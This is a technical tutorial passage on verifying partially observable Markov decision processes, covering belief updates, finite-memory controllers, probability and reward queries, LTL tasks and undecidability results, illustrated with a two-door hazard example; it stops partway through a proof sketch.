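# Verifying agents under partial observability: minimum and maximum probability and reward queries on POMDPs

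## Agents that act without seeing the full state

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models an agent that must act without knowing exactly what state it is in. The agent picks an action, chance determines what happens next, and the agent receives an observation that several states could have produced. The agent could be a robot that senses only the walls around it, a doctor who must choose a treatment before the diagnosis is certain, or an intruder guessing a password. Verification concerns the minimum and maximum probability of an event, or the minimum and maximum expected reward, over every way the agent could behave. If the maximum probability of a crash is one in a thousand, no agent with the same sensors and actions can have a higher probability of crashing, however it makes its decisions.

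*Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) traces the POMDP model to work by Åström in 1965 and the first study of algorithms for it to Smallwood and Sondik in 1973. The model spread through artificial intelligence after *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) introduced AI researchers to the earlier results from operations research. People now use POMDPs for robot navigation, treatment planning, spoken dialogue systems and verification.

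### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov decision process (MDP) models an agent that sees the full state. It has a set of states, an initial state, a set of actions and a transition function P. Each state has a subset of available actions. If the agent takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with probability P(s, a, s′). The process is called "Markov" because these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. An MDP can also have rewards, which are numbers that the agent accumulates by passing through states or taking actions. A reward can also represent a quantity the agent uses up, such as time or energy.

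In *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026) model the children's board game Orchard as an MDP. (Storm is a probabilistic model checker, a program that computes probabilities and expected rewards from models such as MDPs.) The state records how much fruit is left on four trees and how far away a raven is. A die provides the randomness, and the player has a choice only when it shows a basket, which lets them pick any fruit still on the trees. The player wins by clearing the trees before the raven arrives. Even this small game has about 22,500 states.

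An MDP leaves the choice of action to a policy, a rule that picks the next action, or assigns probabilities to the available actions, based on what has happened so far. Once the policy is fixed, the model becomes a Markov chain, which has states and transition probabilities but no choices, so every event of interest has a single probability. In an MDP, the best policy for reaching a target can be memoryless, meaning that it depends only on the current state. This is a large part of why tools handle MDPs efficiently.

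### Hiding the state

A POMDP is an MDP together with a finite set of observations and a function, obs, that assigns one observation to each state. The agent sees only the current state's observation. In the input language of PRISM, another probabilistic model checker, the modeller lists the variables that the agent can see. The example on PRISM's manual page *Partially Observable Models* has three variables, s, l and h. Declaring s and l observable leaves h hidden.

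The one restriction is that two states with the same observation must offer the same actions. Norman, Parker and Zou explain in *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Systems* that the agent can see which actions are available, so if the two states offered different actions, the agent could tell them apart and they should have different observations.

A noisy sensor can give different readings in the same situation. A POMDP whose observations depend only on the state can still model such a sensor if the state includes the latest reading. Norman and colleagues point to a general construction of this kind, which turns any POMDP with random, action-dependent observations into an equivalent, polynomially larger one whose observations depend only on the state.

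An observation-based policy can use only the agent's past observations and actions, so it acts the same way after any two histories that share them, even if the hidden states differed. From here on, "all policies of a POMDP" means all observation-based policies, with unlimited memory.

An agent that remembers what it has observed can sometimes do as well as one that sees the full state. Volk and colleagues hide the fruit counts in the game Orchard, so that the player sees only which kinds of fruit remain available. The best winning probability does not change, because the player can keep count of the fruit that has gone. In a second version, another player steals some fruit at random before the game starts. Counting can then no longer recover the true state, and the best winning probability is 0.65986, compared with 0.66574 for a player who sees the fruit counts.

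Partial observability can also change which action is best. Norman and colleagues analyse a maze of eleven locations in which a robot starts at a random location and senses only the adjacent walls. Three of the corridor squares look identical. When the robot senses one of these squares, it should go north because the walls it senses next will reveal which corridor it is in, even though the direct route to the goal is south in one of the three corridors. Under the best policy, the robot needs 4.3 moves on average, compared with 3.9 if it always knew its location.

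### Controllers with finite memory

A policy that may depend on the whole history is an infinite object, and nobody can write one down in full unless it has some structure. The usual structure is a finite-state controller: a policy with a finite number of memory nodes, which it updates with each observation. Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Permissive Finite-State Controllers of POMDPs using Parameter Synthesis*, define it by four things:

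- a finite set of memory nodes;
- an initial node;
- an action mapping γ, which gives the odds over actions for the current node and observation;
- a memory update δ, which gives the odds over the next node for the current node, observation and chosen action.

A controller with one node remembers nothing and reacts to the current observation alone.

Running such a controller on a POMDP gives a finite Markov chain, whose states are pairs ⟨s, n⟩ of a POMDP state and a memory node. One step of the chain multiplies three probabilities and adds the products up over the actions:

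Pr(⟨s, n⟩ → ⟨s′, n′⟩) = Σₐ γ(n, obs(s))(a) · P(s, a, s′) · δ(n, obs(s), a)(n′)

In an example from Junges and colleagues, the controller chooses an action with probability 0.5, the POMDP then moves to a certain state with probability 0.6, and the controller stays in its node with probability 0.5, so the combined Markov chain makes this move with probability 0.5 · 0.6 · 0.5 = 0.15. (Definitions differ slightly. In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics* (2014), for instance, the memory update uses the observation of the state just entered, not the one just left.) A POMDP with 1,000 states and a controller with 5 nodes give a chain of at most 5,000 states, and solving a system of linear equations gives the probability of reaching a target. Checking one given controller is therefore routine. The difficulty in the rest of the subject comes from having to establish results that hold for every controller.

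How much memory an agent needs depends on the problem. Kaelbling and colleagues study an agent in front of two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the right door gives a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door gives −100. The agent can also listen, which gives −1 and reveals the tiger's side correctly with probability 0.85. After each opening, the tiger moves to a random door and the game starts again. With future rewards discounted, the best policy is to listen until the agent has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. A controller can do this with five nodes by tracking the lead of one side over the other, from −2 to +2. If listening is correct only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five, and the same scheme needs eleven nodes. Kaelbling and colleagues note that there is no known bound on the size of the best controller in terms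 of the size of the problem.

For some queries, no finite controller attains the optimum. *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs* (2026) measures how far the best controller with B bits of memory, and hence at most 2^B nodes, falls short of the best policy that uses the full history. The shortfall disappears with infinitely many nodes because such controllers can represent any policy, as *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) notes.

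### Two doors and a noisy sensor

The running example is a simplified version of the tiger problem. A hazard lies behind the left or the right door, with probability 1/2 each. Each sensor reading gives the hazard's side correctly with probability 0.8 and incorrectly with probability 0.2, and errors are independent across readings. Readings carry no penalty. After a fixed number of readings, n, the agent must open a door, which ends the run.

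In the POMDP, each state records the hazard's side, the number of readings so far and the latest reading. The agent observes all of this except the hazard's side. Until the n-th reading, its only action is to take another reading. After that, it can open the left or the right door. States with the same observation offer the same actions because the observation includes the number of readings. Two final states, which the agent can tell apart, record whether it met the hazard.

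Suppose the first reading is "left". Two stories fit it. Either the hazard is on the left and the sensor was correct, which has probability 0.5 · 0.8 = 0.4, or the hazard is on the right and the sensor erred, which has probability 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.1. Bayes' rule divides the first by the total:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8

The agent should now assign probability 0.8 to the left side and 0.2 to the right. If the second reading is also "left", the agent repeats the update from these probabilities. The left side gets 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.64 and the right side 0.2 · 0.2 = 0.04, so the probability that the hazard is on the left rises to 0.64 / 0.68, or about 0.94. If the second reading is "right" instead, both sides get 0.16 and the probability returns to 1/2.

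Each reading of "left" multiplies the odds that the hazard is on the left by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each reading of "right" divides them by 4. The probability that the hazard is on the left therefore depends only on d, the number of "left" readings minus the number of "right" readings, and equals 4^d / (4^d + 1). For d = 3, this is about 0.985. The observation shows only the latest reading, so an agent that follows the majority of three readings must remember the earlier ones, which a one-node controller cannot do.

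### Beliefs and the belief MDP

The pair (0.8, 0.2) is a belief: the probability distribution over hidden states, given the observations and actions so far. The general update is the same calculation with one addition, because in most models the hidden state can itself move. Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and observes o. The new belief b′ gives each state s′ with obs(s′) = o the probability

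b′(s′) = Σₛ b(s) · P(s, a, s′) / Pr(o | b, a)

and gives every other state zero. The numerator adds up all the ways of arriving in s′. The denominator, Pr(o | b, a), is the sum of those numerators over all states with observation o. It is the probability of making that observation in the first place, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues work through a case in which the hidden state changes. Four squares lie in a row from west to east. The third is a goal that the agent recognises on arrival, and the other three look the same. A step east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes west, and a step into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent starts with belief 1/3 in each ordinary square. After it steps east and does not see the goal, its beliefs in squares one, two and four are 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After another step east without seeing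 the goal, they are 0.100, 0.164 and 0.736. The agent can therefore infer from not seeing the goal that it is probably in square four, past the goal.

A belief contains all the information in the history that is relevant to the future, so a POMDP can be recast as a fully observable MDP whose states are the beliefs. This is called the belief MDP. Taking action a in belief b leads to the updated belief for observation o with probability Pr(o | b, a). The reward of a belief is the average of the state rewards, weighted by the belief.

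Norman and colleagues state the central fact: the smallest and largest probabilities of reaching a target are the same in the belief MDP as in the POMDP, and so are the smallest and largest expected rewards. The argument has three steps:

1. The starting belief and the history of actions and observations together determine the current belief. In the other direction, all the states that a belief considers possible share one observation, so the sequence of beliefs gives the observations back. Each observation-based policy of the POMDP therefore corresponds to a policy of the belief MDP, and the reverse holds as well.
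2. Under a policy and its counterpart, the beliefs occur with the same probabilities in both models, because the chance of the next observation depends on the history only through the belief.
3. If the agent can recognise the target by its observation, then reaching the target in the POMDP is the same event as reaching a belief that puts all its weight on target states.

The two models thus have the same set of achievable probabilities, and so the same minimum and maximum. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the belief MDP, it is enough to consider policies that assign one action to each belief. These policies don't need to remember the history because the belief already summarizes it.

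The drawback of the belief MDP is its size. Each belief has finitely many successors, one for each action and possible observation, but those successors have their own, and new beliefs may keep appearing without end. The two-door example shows both the finite and the infinite case. If the agent may take at most n readings, the lead runs from −n to n, so the probability of a hazard on the left can take only 2n + 1 values, and the belief MDP is finite. Bork and colleagues observe that the belief MDP is finite for every POMDP without cycles, though it may be exponentially larger than the POMDP. If the agent may take any number of readings, every whole number is a possible lead and each gives a different belief. As the lead grows, the probability goes through 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985, approaching 1 without reaching it. A POMDP with only a few states can therefore have infinitely many beliefs, and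 for many queries no algorithm can compute the exact answer.

### Why ask about every policy

Someone planning a robot's route needs only one good policy. A bound over all policies is useful when the person who needs the guarantee cannot choose the policy.

An intruder is the clearest example of an agent that cannot see the full state. Bork and colleagues mention surveillance, where the question is how likely an intruder is to reach a sensitive location, and use the code-breaking game Mastermind to show why it matters what the intruder can observe. An ordinary MDP analysis includes policies that read the secret code from the state, so it finds that the guesser can win immediately. That result is correct for the MDP but useless for judging the actual game. A POMDP analysis excludes those policies and keeps all the ones a real guesser could follow.

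Norman and colleagues apply the same idea to security protocols. One protocol lets a sender pass information to a recipient so that neither can later deny taking part. The sender secretly draws a random number at the start, and a dishonest recipient tries to stop when it has the information but can still deny the exchange. The policy is the recipient's strategy for cheating, and the quantity of interest is the maximum probability of success over all such strategies. Earlier analyses had no hidden variables, so they had to leave the secret draw out of the model.

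An agent that is still learning raises a related problem because its policy keeps changing. For agents that learn by trial and error from rewards, *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) requires every policy in the training sequence to satisfy the safety constraint, but only the last must maximize reward. A bound over all policies, computed before training begins, covers every policy in that sequence. It would also cover a finished agent from an untrusted supplier when the buyer cannot inspect the agent's policy.

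A limit on memory would be hard to justify in all of these cases, because a designer can choose to build a five-node controller but cannot control how much an intruder records. Bork and colleagues therefore put no limit on the memory of the policies they consider. They note that methods restricted to small controllers can find good policies but cannot prove that no better one exists.

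## How the queries are written and what they mean

A verification tool takes queries written in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run (an infinite sequence of states and actions) unfolds over time. Norman and colleagues define such a logic for POMDPs, consisting of a fragment of PCTL (probabilistic computation tree logic) and additional formulas for rewards.

### The P and R operators

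Every formula in the logic has one of two forms:

- P⋈p [ψ] means that the probability of the event ψ meets the bound ⋈ p.
- R⋈q [ρ] means that the expected value of the reward ρ meets the bound ⋈ q.

The symbol ⋈ stands for ≤, <, ≥ or >. For example, P≤0.01 [F crash] means that the probability of ever crashing is at most 0.01.

Events are built from conditions on the current observation, such as "goal" or "not hazard". There are two kinds:

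- α₁ U α₂ ("until") holds for a run that at some time reaches a state satisfying α₂, if every earlier state satisfies α₁.
- α₁ U≤k α₂ ("bounded until") is the same, except that the run must reach α₂ within k steps.

The reachability formula F target is short for "true U target". "Always", written G, can be expressed using F, because a run stays safe forever exactly when it never reaches an unsafe state. For example, P≥0.99 [G safe] is equivalent to P≤0.01 [F unsafe].

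Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, use the until query Pmax=? [¬hazard U goal] for a robot on a small grid. It returns the maximum probability of reaching the goal without first entering the hazard. The robot cannot tell two of the squares apart. If it always goes the same way when it senses one of them, it has no chance of succeeding. A robot with memory can go east twice, which makes it more likely to be in the right square, and then turn south.

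The R operator has three reward formulas. Suppose a run passes through states with rewards 2, 0 and 5 and then reaches the target, and each action adds a reward of 1.

- I=k is the reward of the state at step k, counting the first state as step 0. Here I=2 is 5.
- C≤k is the total reward over the first k steps. Here C≤2 is (2 + 1) + (0 + 1) = 4.
- F target is the total reward until the run reaches the target, not counting the target state's own reward. Here it is (2 + 1) + (0 + 1) + (5 + 1) = 10.

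PRISM's manual page *Property Specification* illustrates the first two formulas with a disk drive that receives requests. I=100 can give the expected queue length after 100 time units, and C≤15.5 can give the expected number of requests lost in the first 15.5 time units. The bound can be fractional because that model uses continuous time, whereas in a POMDP k is a whole number of steps. The third formula suits quantities such as the expected time to finish a task.

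### Why P and R cannot be nested

Full PCTL allows one P operator inside another, as in P≤0.01 [F P≥0.5 [F crash]]. In verification, both operators range over all policies. The inner formula holds in states from which every policy leads to a crash with probability at least 0.5. The whole formula means that, under every policy, the probability of ever entering such a state is at most 0.01.

Synthesis looks for a single policy that satisfies the formula, which makes the inner operator of a nested formula ambiguous. It could still cover every policy from the inner state onwards, or it could cover only the policy being built. If it covers only that policy, changing the policy changes both which states satisfy the inner formula and how likely the agent is to reach them. Norman and colleagues leave out nesting so that the same formulas work for both verification and synthesis, and they note that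 synthesis is considerably harder with nested formulas.

### Turning a claim about every policy into one number

There are infinitely many policies, so no tool can check a claim against each one, but checking the worst case is enough. If the policy most likely to cause a crash does so with probability 0.008, every policy satisfies P≤0.01 [F crash]. Verifying an upper limit on the probability therefore requires Pmax, and verifying a lower limit requires Pmin. Synthesis needs only one policy that meets the limit, so it uses Pmin for an upper limit and Pmax for a lower one.

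| Question | Number needed | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|---|
| Is the probability at most p under every policy? | Pmax | Pmax ≤ p |
| Is the probability at least p under every policy? | Pmin | Pmin ≥ p |
| Is the probability at most p under some policy? | Pmin | Pmin < p |
| Is the probability at least p under some policy? | Pmax | Pmax > p |

If the optimum in either of the last two rows is exactly p, the answer depends on whether some policy attains it. The table also applies to rewards, with Rmin and Rmax in place of Pmin and Pmax.

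Verification and synthesis rely on the same computation. The claim "every policy keeps the probability at or below p" is false exactly when some policy brings it above p, so finding such a policy gives a counterexample.

No algorithm can compute these optima for every POMDP, so tools often return an interval that contains the optimum. Norman and colleagues describe how to check a claim against such an interval. Suppose a tool has shown that Pmin lies between 0.90 and 0.95. The claim "at least 0.85 under every policy" is true, and "at least 0.97" is false. The claim "at least 0.92" is undecided until the tool narrows the interval.

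### The values for the two-door example

In the two-door example, the event of interest is F hazard, meaning that the agent opens the door that hides the hazard. Based on its readings, an agent that wants to avoid the hazard should open the door less likely to hide it, and one that wants to meet the hazard should open the other door.

With no readings, both doors are equally likely to hide the hazard, so every policy meets it with probability 0.5. With one reading, the careful agent goes wrong only when the sensor does, which has probability 0.2. With three readings, it goes wrong when at least two of them are incorrect:

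3 · 0.2² · 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

If the probability of meeting the hazard under any policy is x, swapping the two doors in that policy makes it 1 − x, so Pmax is always 1 − Pmin.

| Readings | Pmin [F hazard] | Pmax [F hazard] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.104 | 0.896 |
| 5 | 0.058 | 0.942 |
| Agent sees the hazard | 0 | 1 |

The second reading makes no difference because it can only confirm or cancel the first, and neither outcome makes the other door the better choice.

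An agent can also achieve any probability between Pmin and Pmax by choosing at random between the careful door and the reckless one, so the interval contains exactly the probabilities that agents with a given sensor can achieve. With three readings, even an agent trying to meet the hazard misses it more than 10% of the time. An analysis that lets the agent see the hazard gives the interval [0, 1], which includes every possible probability.

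Better information can lower the minimum probability and raise the maximum, but it never narrows the interval between them, since an agent can always ignore a reading. The claim P≤0.9 [F hazard] holds for every policy when the agent gets three readings, but at least one policy violates it when the agent gets five. A guarantee over all policies is therefore reliable only if the modeled agent can observe at least as much as the real one.

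### When no policy attains the optimum

Now suppose the agent can take any number of readings and open a door at any time. To try to meet the hazard, it can wait until one side leads by k readings and then open that door. Because the readings favour the true side on average, one side will eventually lead by k with probability 1. The agent then meets the hazard with probability 4^k / (4^k + 1). This approaches 1 as k grows, so Pmax = 1.

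Yet no policy meets the hazard with probability exactly 1. Whenever the agent opens a door, the lead is finite, so there is some chance that the hazard is behind the other door. If the agent never opens a door, it never meets the hazard. This is why Pmax is defined as a supremum, the smallest number that no policy exceeds, and not as the value of a best policy. For the same reason, the strict bound P<1 [F hazard] holds for every policy here, even though Pmax = 1.

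*Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler case. The agent has two actions, wait and commit. Each time it waits, it may move from the first state to the second, but it cannot observe whether it has moved. Committing reaches the target from the second state and a dead end from the first. If each wait moves the agent with probability 1/2, then waiting n times before committing succeeds with probability 1 − (1/2)^n. Each additional wait raises the probability of success, but an agent that waits forever never reaches the target.

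Asadi and colleagues call a target "almost-sure" reachable if some policy reaches it with probability 1, and "limit-sure" reachable if policies can reach it with probability arbitrarily close to 1. In a fully observable MDP the two are the same. In this example, an agent that could see its state would commit as soon as it had moved.

For avoiding a hazard forever, however, *Revelations* proves that if policies can bring the probability of staying safe arbitrarily close to 1, then some policy stays safe with probability exactly 1. So whenever Pmin for a hazard is 0, some policy attains it. In the two-door example with unlimited readings, the agent attains it by reading forever and never opening a door.

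The proof in *Revelations* (2024) shows why there is no gap in this case. If every policy has some chance of failing, then every policy can fail within 2^n − 1 steps, where n is the number of states. A policy that does not randomize then fails with probability at least β^(2^n − 1), where β is the smallest positive transition probability in the model. This bound may be tiny, but it is the same for all such policies, so they cannot get arbitrarily close to perfect safety.

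### What PRISM accepts

For POMDPs, PRISM currently supports only part of this logic, namely the probability of F or U without a step bound and the expected reward until a target. Its list of supported properties does not include bounded until, I=k or C≤k. PRISM also computes results from only a single starting state.

A modeller can work around the missing formulas by adding a step counter to the model. "Reach the goal within k steps" then becomes "reach a state where the goal holds and the counter is at most k". For C≤k, the target is any state where the counter equals k. The counter can be visible to the agent, which could count its own steps anyway. The resulting model has roughly k copies of each original state.

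Queries about actions need a similar change because the logic describes states rather than actions. The PRISM documentation recommends adding a small module whose variable changes from 0 to 1 when the action occurs, then asking for the probability that the variable becomes 1.

PRISM's remaining restriction is that the target must be observable, which means that if one state is a target, every state with the same observation must be one too. The condition before U must be observable in the same way.

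### Targets that the agent cannot see

Many events of interest are invisible to the agent. An intruder may set off a silent alarm, for example. Bork, Katoen and Quatmann (2022), in *Under-Approximating Expected Total Rewards in POMDPs*, show how to turn a POMDP with hidden targets into one with visible targets:

1. Make a copy of each target state and give all the copies one new observation.
2. Redirect every transition that enters a target state to its copy, with the same probability and reward.
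3. Let the agent do nothing in a copy except stay there, with no further reward.

Being able to see whether it has reached the target does not help the agent. Once it has reached the target, the outcome of the query is settled. Before then, it learns only that it has not reached the target yet. An agent in the original model can act as if it has not reached the target, because if it is wrong, its actions no longer matter.

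Suppose one of three switches triggers the target, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the agent may press two. If it gets no feedback, it should press the first two, which succeeds with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. If it can see whether the first press worked, a failure changes the probabilities of the other two switches to 0.6 and 0.4. The agent should still press the second switch next, and its probability of success is still 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.8.

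The same method works for the condition before U. A run that breaks that condition has failed for good, so the model can send it to a visible dead end. The method does not work for an intermediate goal. If the agent must reach a hidden place A and then go to B, its actions after reaching A still matter, and telling it that it has arrived could raise its chance of success.

### Rewards on runs that miss the target

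The reward formula F target adds up rewards until the run reaches the target. Some runs may never reach it, and researchers differ on what reward to assign them. Norman and colleagues assign an infinite reward, so a policy's expected reward is infinite if it has any chance of missing the target. Bork and colleagues use the total accumulated over the infinite run in their 2022 work on expected rewards. In *Path Abstraction for Markov Reward Models* (2026), such runs contribute nothing.

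These conventions can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot has two routes to a charging station. The safe route always arrives and costs 10. The risky route costs 2, but with probability 0.1 the robot falls into a pit on the way and stays there. Its total cost on the risky route is 2 whether or not it falls.

| Value of a run that misses the target | Safe route | Risky route | Rmin | Rmax |
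|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 10 | ∞ | 10 | ∞ |
| Total accumulated | 10 | 2 | 2 | 10 |
| Zero | 10 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 10 |

The safe route minimizes the expected cost with infinite values, while the risky route minimizes it under the other two conventions. The claim that the expected cost is at most 10 under every policy is false in the first row and true in the other two.

In *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, Chen, Forejt and colleagues present a logic for games that includes all three conventions for runs that miss the target, and explain when each is appropriate. Infinity suits the time an algorithm takes, since one that never finishes should not count as fast. The accumulated total suits resources such as energy, which the system uses whether or not it finishes. Zero suits rewards that a designer wants to maximize without favouring runs that never end. *Solving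 Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes infinity as a punishment for missing the target when minimizing costs, and zero as the equivalent when maximizing rewards.

If entering the target gives a reward of 1 and everything else gives 0, the expected accumulated reward is the probability of reaching the target, so Bork and colleagues can handle probabilities and rewards with one method. This would not work if missing the target gave an infinite value.

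Under the infinite convention, Rmin in an MDP is finite exactly when Pmax for reaching the target is 1, as PRISM's documentation notes. This rule fails for POMDPs because Pmax can be 1 without any policy attaining it. This happens in the two-door example with unlimited readings if each reading adds 1 to the reward and the target is "open the safe door". Every policy has some chance of missing the target, so Rmin is infinite. If missed runs count only the reward they have accumulated, Rmin is 0, because the agent can open a door at random without taking a reading.

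The three conventions agree if every policy reaches the target with probability 1, so Pmin [F target] is worth computing before interpreting an expected reward.

### What a bound on expected cost leaves open

An expected cost is an average, and a low average can hide a small chance of a very large cost. Markov's inequality gives the limit. If a cost X is never negative, then for any t > 0:

Pr(X ≥ t) ≤ E[X] / t

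Rmax bounds the probability of a large total reward X, because runs with X ≥ t contribute at least t · Pr(X ≥ t) to the average. If Rmax is 10, the probability of a total reward of 1,000 or more is at most 10/1,000, or 1%, under every policy.

An expected cost describes only the average over runs. A system that always costs 10 has the same expected cost as one that costs nothing in 99% of runs and 1,000 in the other 1%. If a cost of 1,000 represents a destroyed robot, the second system destroys a robot in 1% of runs. Chen and colleagues make the same point about their own reward formulas and add properties that bound the reward of individual runs.

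A modeller can find the maximum probability of a large cost in a POMDP by storing the accumulated cost in the state and computing Pmax [F cost ≥ 1000]. If the agent cannot observe its costs, the stored cost must also be hidden, because seeing it could tell the agent something about the state. The redirection used for hidden targets can reveal only the moment when the cost reaches 1,000.

### Tasks with several stages or no end

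Some tasks do not fit a single until formula. A robot may have to collect a part before going to a workbench, or patrol a building forever. Linear temporal logic (LTL) expresses such tasks by combining temporal operators within one event. Kwiatkowska and colleagues list several common patterns:

- G F a: a holds infinitely often.
- F G a: from some time onwards, a always holds.
- G (a → F b): whenever a holds, b holds at that time or later.

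There is still only one P operator, around the whole event, so the ambiguity of nested P operators does not arise.

A tool translates an LTL formula into an automaton, a finite machine that reads the labels of the states in a run and tracks progress. For "collect the part, then reach the workbench", the automaton needs three states: waiting for the part, waiting for the workbench, and done. The tool then combines the automaton with the POMDP into a product whose states are pairs (s, q) of a POMDP state s and an automaton state q. Taking action a in (s, q) leads to (s′, q′) with probability P(s, a, s′) if the automaton moves from q to q′ on reading the label of s, and with probability 0 otherwise.

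The agent's observations stay the same. If the agent cannot see the labels, it cannot see the automaton's state either, so its belief must cover both the POMDP state and the automaton state. *Point-Based Methods for Model Checking in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Bouton, Tumova and Kochenderfer, 2020) does not require observable labels.

For a task that a run completes in finite time, "done" is a target in the product, so the LTL query becomes an ordinary reachability query. If the target is hidden, the modeller can redirect it to a visible sink.

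Tasks without an end are harder because no single moment determines whether they are satisfied. Bouton and colleagues use a Rabin automaton, which has one or more pairs of state sets (L, K). It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits K infinitely often and L only finitely often. In a fully observable MDP, the tool searches for end components, which are sets of states where some policy can keep the agent forever. An end component is accepting if the agent can satisfy the acceptance condition while staying inside it. An agent that reaches an accepting end component can satisfy the formula with probability 1, so the problem again reduces to reachability.

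### Why accepting regions can be too optimistic

Bouton and colleagues apply the same reduction to POMDPs. They find the accepting regions from the true states of the product, give a reward of 1 for reaching them, and state as a theorem that the maximum reward equals the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. However, an agent may be in an accepting region without knowing which state in that region it occupies, and different states may require different actions.

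A variant of the two-door example shows the problem. The agent has no sensor, the hazard never moves, and the agent must open a door in every round without meeting the hazard. An agent that could see the hazard would always open the other door, so both possible starting states are in accepting regions. The reduction therefore gives probability 1 from the start. But without a sensor the agent has to guess in the first round, so its best probability is 0.5.

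Zhou, Gao and Yu (2026) identify this problem in *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* and construct a small POMDP in which it makes the resulting policy fail. The agent must visit either of two states infinitely often and avoid two others. With the rewards of Bouton and colleagues, the solver returned a probability of 1, but the policy's actual probability of satisfying the formula was 0. The solver had stopped planning at a state it counted as a success, so the policy lacked an action the agent needed afterwards.

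Regardless of what the agent can observe, a run that satisfies the formula ends up in an accepting end component with probability 1. If the chosen regions include all of these components, the maximum probability of reaching those regions is an upper bound on the maximum probability of satisfying the formula. This bound can prove that no policy exceeds p, but not that some policy achieves p.

Zhou and colleagues obtain a lower bound using the support of a belief, the set of states with positive probability. They call a support winning if a single policy, using only the supports it passes through, satisfies the formula with probability 1 from every state in the set. The reward of a belief is the largest probability it assigns to any winning support it contains. In the two-door variant, each hidden state is a winning support by itself, but the two together are not, because they require different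 doors. The reward is therefore 0.5, which is correct. Adding the two probabilities would again give the mistaken value of 1.

A planner that stops at the first belief with a positive reward can miss a higher reward later. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, a belief assigns 0.1 to a winning support, but one more action raises this to 0.73. Their planner therefore compares the value of stopping with the value of continuing. On the POMDP where the earlier method achieved 0, their planner found a policy that satisfies the formula with probability at least 0.8. The bound can still be below the true maximum, because some policies succeed in ways that an analysis of supports cannot certify.

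A query can also state the task in terms of what the agent believes. *Control Synthesis in Partially Observable Environments for Complex Perception-Related Objectives* (2025) uses a version of LTL whose basic conditions are inequalities on the belief, and describes it as more expressive than LTL over hidden states. In the two-door example, one such condition is "the agent assigns probability at least 0.98 to one side". With unlimited readings, the agent can satisfy this with probability 1 by reading until one side leads by three. This does not guarantee that the belief is correct, because in about 1.5% of runs the agent will be confident about the wrong door.

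## Which queries an algorithm can answer

In an MDP, an algorithm can compute Pmin and Pmax for reaching a target in polynomial time, which means that the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The standard method, as Bertrand, Bouyer and colleagues (2020), in *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs*, recall, is to solve a linear program. For Pmax, the program has one variable x(s) ≥ 0 for each state s, with x(s) = 1 for target states. Every other state has one inequality for each available action a:

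x(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · x(s′), summed over all s′

The smallest numbers that satisfy every inequality are the maximum probabilities of reaching the target.

Hiding the state makes the problem much harder, even with a finite horizon (a fixed limit on the number of steps). Fijalkow and colleagues report that deciding whether some policy for a finite-horizon POMDP achieves a given total reward is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. All known algorithms for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The number of possible histories also grows exponentially with the horizon. With two actions and two possible observations per step, there are 4^20 histories of 20 steps, or about a trillion.

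Without a limit on the number of steps, the threshold question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly decide for every POMDP whether Pmax exceeds a given number. A tool may still find Pmax for a particular POMDP, and in the two-door example a few lines of arithmetic were enough.

### No algorithm can approximate Pmax

Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003) proved in *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems* that no algorithm can approximate Pmax for every POMDP either, although an approximate value would be enough for most purposes. The key construction comes from Condon and Lipton (2005), *On the Complexity of Space Bounded Interactive Proofs*, which first appeared in 1989. This construction implies that no algorithm can separate POMDPs with Pmax above 2/3 from those with Pmax below 1/3, even if it is never given a POMDP with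 a value in between.

Fijalkow (2017), in *Undecidability Results for Probabilistic Automata*, states the same result for any two constants strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.99 and 0.01. An algorithm that estimated Pmax with an error of at most 0.48 would return at least 0.51 when Pmax is 0.99 or more, and at most 0.49 when it is 0.01 or less. It would therefore separate the two cases, which is impossible. The same argument rules out every fixed error below 1/2. Answering 1/2 for every model already keeps the error to at most 1/2, so no algorithm can guarantee a smaller error than that.

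The result holds even for blind POMDPs, in which the agent observes nothing, so a policy is a sequence of actions chosen in advance. Automata theorists call these models probabilistic automata and call the sequences words.

### How the proof encodes a computer

Condon and Lipton start from the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve: deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop. They work with counter machines, simple computers with a finite set of control states and two counters that can each hold a whole number of any size. These machines can carry out any computation. For each counter machine, they build a blind POMDP whose Pmax is high if the machine halts and low if it does not.

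The agent's actions are symbols, and it must repeatedly write out the machine's run from start to halt. It writes a counter value of 5 as a block of five identical letters. The POMDP's transitions check each symbol as it arrives. A finite number of states is enough to check that each control state follows correctly from the previous one. The counters are harder to check because this requires comparing two blocks of letters that can be arbitrarily long.

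The solution, which extends a method of Freivalds, compares the blocks by flipping coins. Suppose that the blocks have i and j letters and should be equally long. The game has two sides, "double" and "sum", and each side makes two attempts at getting only heads:

- Double flips two coins for each letter of the first block in one attempt, and two coins for each letter of the second block in the other.
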